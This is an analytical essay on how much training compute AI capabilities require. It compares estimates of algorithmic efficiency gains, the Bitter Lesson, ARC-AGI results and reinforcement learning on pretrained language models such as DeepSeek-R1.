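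One reader objected that Byrnes relied on a study of half a dozen techniques when the field had produced more than 40, including an optimizer called Muon that saves a factor of 2 by itself. Gundlach replied that the study was meant to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate, which ends in 2023, and that many of the missing techniques came later. Another reader pointed out that Ho and colleagues had data on models of similar size from different years, which should in principle separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. This reader conceded that compute tracks time so closely in the data that the separation is very noisy.

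Data may account for more of the progress than any change to the network. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues this, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took public training recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's, and text collections from the same years, and trained models on different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

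Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but their figures suggest some overlap. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, whereas the combined improvement they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same shortfall when they combined improvements to the transformer. The experiment also starts after the switch from LSTMs, so it leaves out the largest change of method. Careful data selection may help small models most. Patel and Han suggest that large models have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text, and Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps less as compute grows and eventually does harm.

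The studies of loss and of benchmarks measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, which better training data improves only slightly. Patel and Han were changing the training text, so they couldn't compare models by loss and measured their answers to questions instead.

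The fastest estimates concern how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with the best ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked at models released from 2023 to 2025. It found that the least training compute any model had used to reach a given capability score fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Many small models learn from the outputs of larger ones, a technique known as distillation. The compute used for the larger model usually isn't counted, so some of the measured saving is compute that someone else used. Distillation can't have the same effect on the first model to reach a new capability level.

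| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, against LSTMs | Loss, with compute growing each year | 1.63-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, against dense transformers | The same models | None |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018 | About 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold |
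| MIRI | Least compute for a capability score, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Anson Ho, who led the work behind the eight-month figure, has since written for Epoch AI that he is less confident in it. He accepts that scale dependence and better data probably both explain much of what he measured. He also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the model wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good methods in any given year, which could mean that true progress was up to nine times slower. Even so, his best guess for recent progress is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, because he now includes training done after pretraining. He notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence.

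Cotra's discount of about 1.3-fold a year is therefore close to Byrnes's figure for refinements to the transformer. The faster rates would also fail the GPT-2 test. At three-fold a year, two years of progress give a factor of 9, far below the factor of several hundred that separates an LSTM from GPT-2.

Scale dependence may also affect when researchers find new methods. Forethought argues that growing compute makes such methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 at current scales, so a researcher who stumbled on it would notice the advantage. A review for Epoch AI similarly found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer only partly fits this pattern, since its advantage was already almost eightfold in models small enough to train on a single chip.

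## Whether successful new methods used more or less compute than the old

The transformer reduced the compute needed for translation, and developers then used it in much larger training runs. Grok 4, a transformer from 2025, took about 20 million times as much compute as the largest translation model of 2017. Whether a new method "uses less compute" therefore depends on which of three amounts we mean:

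- Matching compute is what the new method needs to equal the old method's best result.
- Debut compute is what developers used in the new method's first clear success.
- Mature compute is what they used after years of scaling the method up.

Matching compute is the only one of these measures that is a compute requirement, because debut and mature compute also depend on how much compute developers could afford and how far they wanted to go beyond the old result.

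In image recognition, EfficientNet surpassed the 2010 ImageNet winner with about an eighth of its training compute or less. But it used about as much as the 2011 winner, so whether it used less compute depends on which old system we choose. The comparison also depends on the date, because the compute needed to match an old system keeps falling as researchers refine the new method. AlexNet used at least as much compute as the 2010 winner in 2012, and EfficientNet came seven years later. Mature vision systems used more compute than the old ones, with the trend reaching about 6 × 10^21 FLOP by 2022.

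### Translation and speech

The earliest translation programs applied dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists had written, so they needed no training compute. The statistical systems that replaced them counted how often words and phrases corresponded in large collections of translated text. Neural systems took over in the mid-2010s, starting with recurrent networks such as Google's Seq2Seq (2014) and GNMT (2016).

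Hernandez and Brown use an estimate of 4 × 10^19 FLOP for training Seq2Seq. They don't compare it with the statistical systems, which almost certainly used far less. A system that performed a million operations on each of 300 million words would use 3 × 10^14, less than a hundred-thousandth of Seq2Seq's total. Neural translation therefore had a much higher debut compute than the method it replaced. Its matching compute is unknown, since a smaller network might have matched the statistical systems.

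The transformer's matching compute is easier to estimate because its developers recorded its performance during training. On English-to-French translation, the base model reached Seq2Seq's level about 20% of the way through its run, at 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP, which gives the 61-fold reduction mentioned earlier. The larger model reached GNMT's level after 68% of its run, at 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a ninefold reduction in one year.

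The table also includes the chess figures given earlier. Its figure for mature transformers comes from general language modelling, because translation is now one of many tasks that large language models do.

| Change of method | Old method's training FLOP | Matching compute | Debut compute | Mature compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted features to deep networks, images | 1 to 5 × 10^17 (2010 winner) | At most about 10^16, by 2019 | 5 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^21 |
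| Statistical to recurrent translation | Probably below 10^15 | Unknown | 4 × 10^19 | 10^20 to 10^21 |
| Recurrent networks to transformers | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Search to self-play, chess | Very little | 4 × 10^21 | 10^22 | Unknown |

The transformer is the only one of the four that clearly beat its predecessor with less training compute from the start. It replaced a method that already relied on large amounts of training. The others replaced methods that used human knowledge or search to do what the new methods did through training.

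In the 1970s, DARPA, the American military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition contest between programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract and programs built on hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that infer the most likely sequence of sounds behind a recording. The statistical programs won, and they did much more computation, though the amounts are less clear than the order of events.

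Researchers applied deep networks to speech recognition before they applied them to ImageNet. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) dates the change to between 2009, when participants at a workshop argued that deep networks were needed, and 2012, when four leading speech laboratories published a joint statement in their favour. The early neural recognisers usually kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the part that scored individual sounds. Similarly, AlphaGo kept tree search, so in both cases the new method's compute includes much of the old method's.

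### Training compute since 1952

Sevilla and colleagues collected training compute for 123 notable learning systems from the 1950s to 2022. When deep learning arrived, training compute began to grow faster, but it didn't jump, as it should have if new paradigms needed much more compute from the start. Before 2010, it doubled about every 21 months, a roughly 50-fold increase in ten years. Afterward it doubled about every six months, a millionfold increase in ten years.

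This fits the ImageNet results, in which AlexNet used about as much compute as the 2010 winner and later networks used thousands of times more. The start of the deep learning era is uncertain, and Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 to 2012, the year of AlexNet. Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips since at least 2006, and some earlier networks were as large or as deep as AlexNet. Choosing 2010 instead of 2012 barely changes the growth rates.

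In late 2015, companies began to train systems such as AlphaGo with two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the existing trend. Sevilla and colleagues attribute this jump mainly to corporate budgets. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, was so far above the trend that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute in 2020, by one estimate they cite. A year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same level of play with about an eighth of the compute, so AlphaGo Zero's total was a poor guide to how much that level required.

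The systems in the large-scale group were chosen by eye, and the paper says the distinction is uncertain. The steeper growth after 2010 doesn't depend on that distinction.

Compute use has continued to grow at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used for leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. That period includes mixture-of-experts models and the introduction of reasoning models in 2024. Better methods have not led developers to use less compute. When a method gives more performance per FLOP, each extra FLOP is worth more, so companies have bought more of them.

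### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered an explanation for this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that use growing computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". In his account, researchers repeatedly build what they know about a problem into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more search or more learning.

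Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In each, researchers had planned as though their compute would stay fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, compute became much cheaper, and the methods that won were those that could use more of it.

This argument concerns mature compute. It implies that a successful method will keep improving with more compute over a wide range, so developers will eventually use a lot of it. If so, a new paradigm is less likely to reduce total demand for chips.

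The history in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" doesn't imply that a learning method needs a lot of compute to match a handcrafted one. If a handcrafted method levels off at 10^17 FLOP, a learning method might equal it with 10^16 FLOP or might need 10^20, and either would be consistent with that history. "The Bitter Lesson" gives no compute figures for either kind of method. It does say that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, which suggests that the older method often does better at small scales. Handcrafted image features in 2012 and chess programs on 1990s computers are examples.

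Chess also complicates the contrast between knowledge and computation, because Deep Blue combined massive search with thousands of features that people had chosen. Even the vision networks that Sutton praises have some knowledge built in, since convolutional networks are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Sutton allows that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he argues that they tend to in practice, partly because researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other.

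The argument also relies on compute continuing to grow, which Sutton attributes to its falling cost. By Epoch AI's figures, chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, while training compute has grown fivefold a year. Cheaper chips now account for about a quarter of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest comes from higher spending, which can't rise that fast indefinitely. If spending growth slowed, methods with a low matching compute would have more of an advantage than they did in Sutton's examples.

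### Savings before a capability first appears

Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest compute savings come before anyone can measure them. Their 44-fold figure leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved over earlier systems. Savings also go unmeasured whenever a system does something for the first time, because researchers rarely enlarge an older system until it matches the new one.

They support this with a limiting case. Many problems can in principle be solved by trying every possibility, but this would take an astronomical amount of compute. Researchers must therefore have reduced the requirement by an astronomical factor before the first working system. The reductions from later refinements look tiny by comparison, so the requirement for a given capability may often fall faster before the capability appears than after.

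Their more realistic example is the guess, mentioned at the start, that DQN would have needed at least a thousand times AlphaGo's compute to play Go as well. DQN learned to play Atari video games by estimating the value of each possible action, without searching ahead. To test the guess, a researcher would train increasingly large versions of DQN on Go, fit a scaling law and use it to estimate the compute needed to match AlphaGo. Hernandez and Brown also suggest that new capabilities in general might represent a compute saving of 100-fold or more that they did not measure.

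The estimates in earlier sections partly support Hernandez and Brown's view. The Go methods of 2006 would probably have needed at least 130 times AlphaGo's compute to reach professional level, and an LSTM about 600 times GPT-2's compute to match GPT-2. Both figures are in the range Hernandez and Brown expect. The evidence from image recognition is less clear. Hernandez and Brown believed AlexNet brought a significant saving in compute, but the results described earlier are also consistent with almost no saving.

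Hernandez and Brown's reasoning suggests that the compute needed for a capability falls faster before the capability exists. If this is right, it undermines Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than their study measured. Both views could be partly right, because progress toward an unreached capability could be slow in most years and then very fast in the year when somebody finds a suitable method. Any steady rate would then be misleading.

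However, a capability usually appears soon after somebody cuts the compute it needs to a practical level, so looking back from its first appearance is likely to reveal a large saving just before. That doesn't show that a similar saving is coming soon for a capability still out of reach. Hernandez and Brown also warn that comparisons with brute force can produce numbers too large to be informative, and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

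They were also cautious about extending their results to other kinds of task. They thought some reasoning tasks might benefit much less from the techniques behind the 44-fold saving, even though those techniques were fairly general.

### Small networks on the ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, gives a more recent test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the yearly contest's technical report, every puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public.

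Large language models solve these puzzles after training on a large part of the internet. In 2025, ARC Prize gave its top research award to a paper on a very different approach, a tiny recursive network trained only on puzzles. The network runs the same few layers repeatedly to improve a draft answer.

Mithil Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that an ordinary small transformer can do as well as these recursive networks. It trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. That took at most about 10^18 FLOP, whereas training a leading language model takes 10^25 or more. If the 67 cents covered all 400 public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, each cost under a fifth of a cent. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.04 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.

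Vakde's network trains on the worked examples in the puzzles it will be tested on, without seeing the test answers. New puzzles therefore require more training, which makes it hard to separate training compute from inference compute, but the total is still tiny.

The methods' scores differ more on the harder second version, where Vakde's network scored only 7%. The scores below come from different subsets of the puzzles, so small differences mean little.

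| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, symbolic search, 2026 | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, contest winner, 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Network with 76 million parameters, 2026 | 35.7% | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Fields Model, contest winner, 2026 | 91.3% | At most about $0.42 |

The 2025 figures come from ARC Prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the new contest results and the score of the 76-million-parameter network, which also learned from scratch. The network came within two points of what the best commercial model on the list had scored a year earlier. So on this narrow task, small specialised networks need far less compute than the language models of 2025 to reach similar scores, but larger systems were scoring much higher by then.

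AlexNot uses no neural network. As Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, it searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by patterns they wrote by hand. It costs less than a five-thousandth as much per puzzle as NVARC and solves about half as many. Sutton's account would predict both its low cost and its low score. But combining AlexNot with NVARC raised the contest score to 31.5%, so the handwritten knowledge still improved a system based on learning.

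The cost of the 2026 winner is harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a $50 limit for contest entrants to run 120 puzzles, which works out to the 42 cents per puzzle. The limit doesn't cover any training before the contest run. Some entrants in the related contest for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with no stated rules, used free pretrained models. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs ran a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen in one round. Training that model on 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A forecaster who looked only at the contest budget would miss this large training run, which somebody else paid for, and conclude that the task needs almost no compute.

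Scores also vary with the software around the model. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Because the score rose about 30 points without any new training, it is hard to say how much training compute the task requires.

None of these small systems can write an essay or a computer program. A language model's training compute is spread over everything it can do, while all of Vakde's went into one type of puzzle. The ARC-AGI results show that a different method can need far less compute for a particular task. They are weak evidence for Byrnes's expectation that a different method could also achieve general intelligence with far less compute.

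### State-space and diffusion language models

Two other designs compete with transformers on language. A state-space model reads text in order and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size, as an LSTM does. Its memory updates are simple enough that a chip can compute many of them in parallel during training. The closely related xLSTM did better than dense transformers in the comparison described earlier, so this family's matching compute may already be slightly lower than theirs. No model in the family has debuted at the scale of the leading models, which still descend from the GPT design.

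A diffusion language model starts with every token in a text hidden and fills them in over a series of passes, many at a time. This can be fast because the chip works on the whole text in parallel, but it usually takes more arithmetic. To write 1,000 tokens, a transformer that stores its earlier calculations processes each token about once, while a simple diffusion model that takes 50 passes processes each token 50 times.

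Diffusion models have a similar handicap in training. An ordinary transformer learns from a prediction at every token. A common type of diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens, half on average, and learns only from predicting those, so it gets about half as many predictions from each pass. It may make up for this when text is scarce, since it can hide different tokens each time it returns to the same passage. If diffusion models replaced transformers, it would probably be because they were faster or made better use of limited data. An old estimate of the FLOP required could then be too low, which people who expect new paradigms to save compute seldom discuss.

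### Which methods enter the record

Almost all of this evidence concerns methods that succeeded. Sevilla and colleagues included a system if it had over 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major advance in performance or wide use. These criteria would exclude a method that used a huge amount of compute and failed, or one that saved a lot of compute on a task few people cared about. The researchers also counted only the final training run and left out a few systems with unusually low compute, often from new areas such as poker.

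The bias doesn't necessarily account for the steeper growth after 2010. Sevilla and colleagues expect that adding more obscure systems would make growth before 2010 look slightly slower and recent growth slightly faster, which would increase the contrast. The bias is a bigger problem for estimating how much compute a typical new method requires, because the data leave out the failures.

Measurements of savings have the same weakness. In a 2013 study of six fields, Katja Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Hernandez and Brown repeat her warning to treat this as optimistic, since people notice and measure problems where progress is fast. The largest measured gain they knew of in related fields outside machine learning, over a comparable period, was in mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation problem common in business.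 Software for solving these problems doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a company that sold such software designed the benchmark and did the analysis.

Winning methods have also had to suit the hardware of their time. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be good at multiplying the dense grids of numbers that neural networks use. GoogLeNet's design started from the idea of a sparse network, one with most of its connections missing, but grouped the remaining calculations into dense blocks because the chips handled those best. A method that needed a tenth of the FLOP in an irregular pattern might have run more slowly and been forgotten, so its low compute requirement would be missing from comparisons of successful methods.

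The same pressure will apply to the next paradigm. Companies own millions of chips built for dense arithmetic, so a method that uses them well has a better chance of being noticed and scaled up. Whichever method becomes dominant will therefore probably use a lot of compute once it matures, even if a method with much lower requirements exists. The kind of brain-like algorithm Byrnes expects, with sparse connections, would use these chips poorly, so it would have to overcome that disadvantage or would need different chips.

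## Reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models

Developers make reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning (RL) to a pretrained language model, so the compute for the new paradigm includes the compute for the old one. Most of the changes of method described so far replaced the old method outright. Training AlexNet didn't require handcrafted features, and a transformer doesn't start from a trained LSTM.

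Suppose a forecaster estimated in 2023 that some capability would take 10^28 FLOP of pretraining. If RL adds to pretraining, the old estimate is still useful but needs a correction. The capability might now take 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, plus some RL and the compute to generate longer answers. If RL instead reset the requirement, the old estimate would be no help, because the new figure could be almost anything.

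### Learning to reason from checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a pretrained mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token. They then repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning first and a final result at the end.
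2. A program checks each result against the known solution, or runs the code the model has written, and rewards the correct answers.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on this quantity:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

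If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the model can develop its own approach.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore has to succeed some of the time before training can improve it. If it answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in a group of 16 is 1 − (1 − p)^16. That is 93% when p is 15.6%, the model's initial score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. When p is one in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%, and when p is one in a million, only about one group in 60,000 contains a correct answer.

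After 10,400 steps and about 5 million answers, the model's AIME score had risen to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, as it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero because it had seen no human examples of such reasoning after pretraining. The released model, R1, learned from some examples, mainly to make its reasoning readable, and scored 79.8%.

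The same training had failed on smaller models. DeepSeek's researchers first tried a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, but both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, did improve, reaching 22.3% with RL, compared with 7.9% for the version tuned to follow instructions. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. RL requires some existing ability at the task, which developers can get from more pretraining compute or more relevant text.

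### How much pretraining is it worth?

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which they assumed to be GPT-4o with further training. On a test of advanced science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The further training that produced the reasoning models probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the original models.

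*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single capability score, which gives a rough check from a different dataset. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and o1, at its highest setting, 2.28. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to improve mainly through pretraining. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Despite that increase, GPT-4.5 scored below o1.

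We can use these scores to estimate a range for how much extra pretraining compute would match o1's lead of 0.51 over GPT-4o. If the tenfold increase in pretraining compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 caused the whole 0.49 rise in score, o1's lead matches the gain from about an 11-fold increase. But GPT-4o had already improved on GPT-4 through better methods. If GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4, the tenfold increase added only 0.32, and o1's lead matches the gain from about a 40-fold increase.

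The same calculation helps with the earlier question about GPT-5, which by one estimate took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Matching its score of 2.65 with pretraining alone would have taken between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. The calculation rests on very few models, and part of the difference comes from other improvements made in the meantime. Still, the lower end of the range agrees with the old pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation, so the "5" in the model's name is less misleading than its training compute alone suggests.

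The gain varies a lot between tasks. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests they examined. Reasoning helped a great deal with competition mathematics, for example, but little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found uneven progress. Progress sped up on three measures centred on programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, which allows models only five attempts at unusual coding problems and no outside tools. Developers can apply RL most easily to programming and mathematics because answers in those areas are easy to check automatically. A forecaster who applied the tenfold gain to every capability would probably be too optimistic about many of them.

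Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of the training from that of the longer answers. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and attributed about half the gain to each. If the total gain is tenfold, each half is a factor of about three. Ord looked at the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* and attributed most of the gain to longer answers, since the older model did only slightly worse than the new one would have done at the same length. Part of the disagreement arises because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and Ho and Berg counted the benefit of that as an effect of training.

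But longer answers do little for a model that hasn't learned to use them. In DeepSeek's tests, taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The 64 attempts were independent, so the model couldn't use one to correct a mistake in another.

### Where the gains level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance rises with RL compute. Their main measure was the share of unseen mathematics problems that a model solved. It followed an S-shaped curve:

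R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, and M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve, and was about 2 for the team's best method. With B at 2, a run gets 1% of the total gain at a tenth of M, half at M, 90% at three times M and 99% at ten times M, so almost all the improvement comes within a hundredfold range of compute. The pretraining curves described earlier have no such range, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining loss.

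Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters and correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. Many of the techniques they tested changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling. Others raised the ceiling, such as letting the model write longer answers. In one set-up, doing the last step of the model's arithmetic more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

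A larger pretrained model also had a much higher performance ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that runs 17 billion parameters on each token, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. This is the clearest evidence that RL adds to the old requirement instead of resetting it. If the target is above the small model's ceiling, no amount of RL with that method will reach it, and the developer has to do more pretraining. Forethought thinks the gain from RL probably grows with scale, though it says nobody has shown this conclusively. If so, the tenfold estimate would be too low for larger models.

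*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that scores usually level off only late in RL training, at far more compute than most teams can afford, so most developers may never see the ceiling. Before that, each doubling of RL compute adds about the same number of points. In mathematics, the study's forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute used to fit the curve, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. A forecast of advanced AI would have to extend such a curve over several orders of magnitude.

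### Ord's estimate of the price

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimated how RL scales over a longer range, using graphs that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. Making o1's reasoning 100 times longer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Increasing RL compute tenfold therefore improves the score about as much as tripling the reasoning length, and later graphs for o3 and GPT-5 seemed to fit the same pattern.

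He then compared RL with pretraining, citing estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same gain, so matching that step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

Early increases in RL compute added little to total training compute because RL started as a small share of it. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, so a tenfold increase in RL would have raised the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord wrote in November 2025 that developers might get one or two more jumps in reasoning by scaling RL before it became too expensive.

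Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says the evidence for this is thin. OpenAI's original graphs had no numbers on the compute axis, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the RL method. In Khatri and colleagues' study, the best method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common alternative. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

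The exchange rate between RL and reasoning length can't hold everywhere, either. If it did, a purely pretrained model with answers 100 times as long would match the same model after a 10,000-fold increase in RL. GPT-4o's results with 64 attempts suggest that it would fall far short. According to Epoch AI, RL also lets models complete some tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. Ord's slopes are best read as describing OpenAI's models between 2024 and 2025, and they give reason to expect that the first tenfold gain took unusually little compute.

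### Better odds or new abilities?

Whether RL can replace pretraining also depends on whether it teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original pretrained models caught up and often solved more problems. The study concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally, but doesn't extend the model's abilities beyond what it had after pretraining.

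Khatri and colleagues cite a conflicting result. ProRL, another 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported that the trained model found strategies the original lacked. That run was much longer than usual for such a small model, so the limit in the first study may be partly due to short training. Both experiments used small models, and neither can establish what happens with the far larger amounts of RL that leading developers now use.

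RL may lower the compute needed for a task even if it only makes a pretrained model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem 1% of the time and RL raises this to 80%. With a perfect way to check answers, finding a solution takes about 100 attempts on average with the original model and 1.25 after RL. If each attempt is the same length, RL cuts the inference compute by a factor of 80 without adding any ability. Without a checker, the original model's rare successes are nearly useless because nobody can tell them apart from the failures.

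### Copying a model that already reasons

A developer who can use an existing reasoning model has a cheaper option, which is to train a smaller model to imitate its answers. DeepSeek compared this kind of distillation with RL, starting from models with 32 billion parameters:

| Test | RL on the 32-billion-parameter model | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 91.6% | 94.3% |
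| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation also took less compute. DeepSeek trained two or three times on about 800,000 examples averaging 5,400 tokens, using roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The RL run took more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers in each. If those answers averaged 5,000 tokens, generating and training on them took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that distillation, unlike RL, lets a small model solve problems that its original version could not.

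The saving excludes the compute needed to train the teacher, R1, before the 32-billion-parameter model could learn from it. DeepSeek reports 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's RL and related work, which would be about 3 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP if chips reach 5% to 20% of their top speed during RL, as Epoch AI assumes. R1's pretraining took a few times 10^24 FLOP.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, show that which of two models looks more efficient can depend on whether one counts parameters or fine-tuning compute. They had one teacher model answer the same questions with its reasoning switched on and off, then trained small models on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning scored 43.7%, close to the 45.0% of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the plain answers. But the larger model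 took 1.6 times less compute to fine-tune, because the plain answers were much shorter.

That comparison starts from already pretrained models. If both were trained on the same amount of text, pretraining the larger one took nearly five times as much compute, and pretraining usually takes far more compute than this kind of fine-tuning. The larger model with plain answers is therefore the better choice for a practitioner who downloads free models, but the smaller model with reasoning needs less training compute if a developer is starting from nothing.

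### What developers now spend

RL at first added little to the compute used for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL compute at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, measured in GPU-hours. The share in FLOP was probably nearer 2%, because much of RL is spent generating answers, and chips do less arithmetic per hour during that step.

The compute used for RL grew quickly. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If its 5 × 10^26 FLOP were split evenly, the RL alone took about 12 times as much compute as all of GPT-4's training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, spent more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. Most leading developers don't publish the share of compute they spend on RL. Lambert's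 *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (November 2026) compared the resources needed for the most advanced post-training to those needed for pretraining at the start of 2023.

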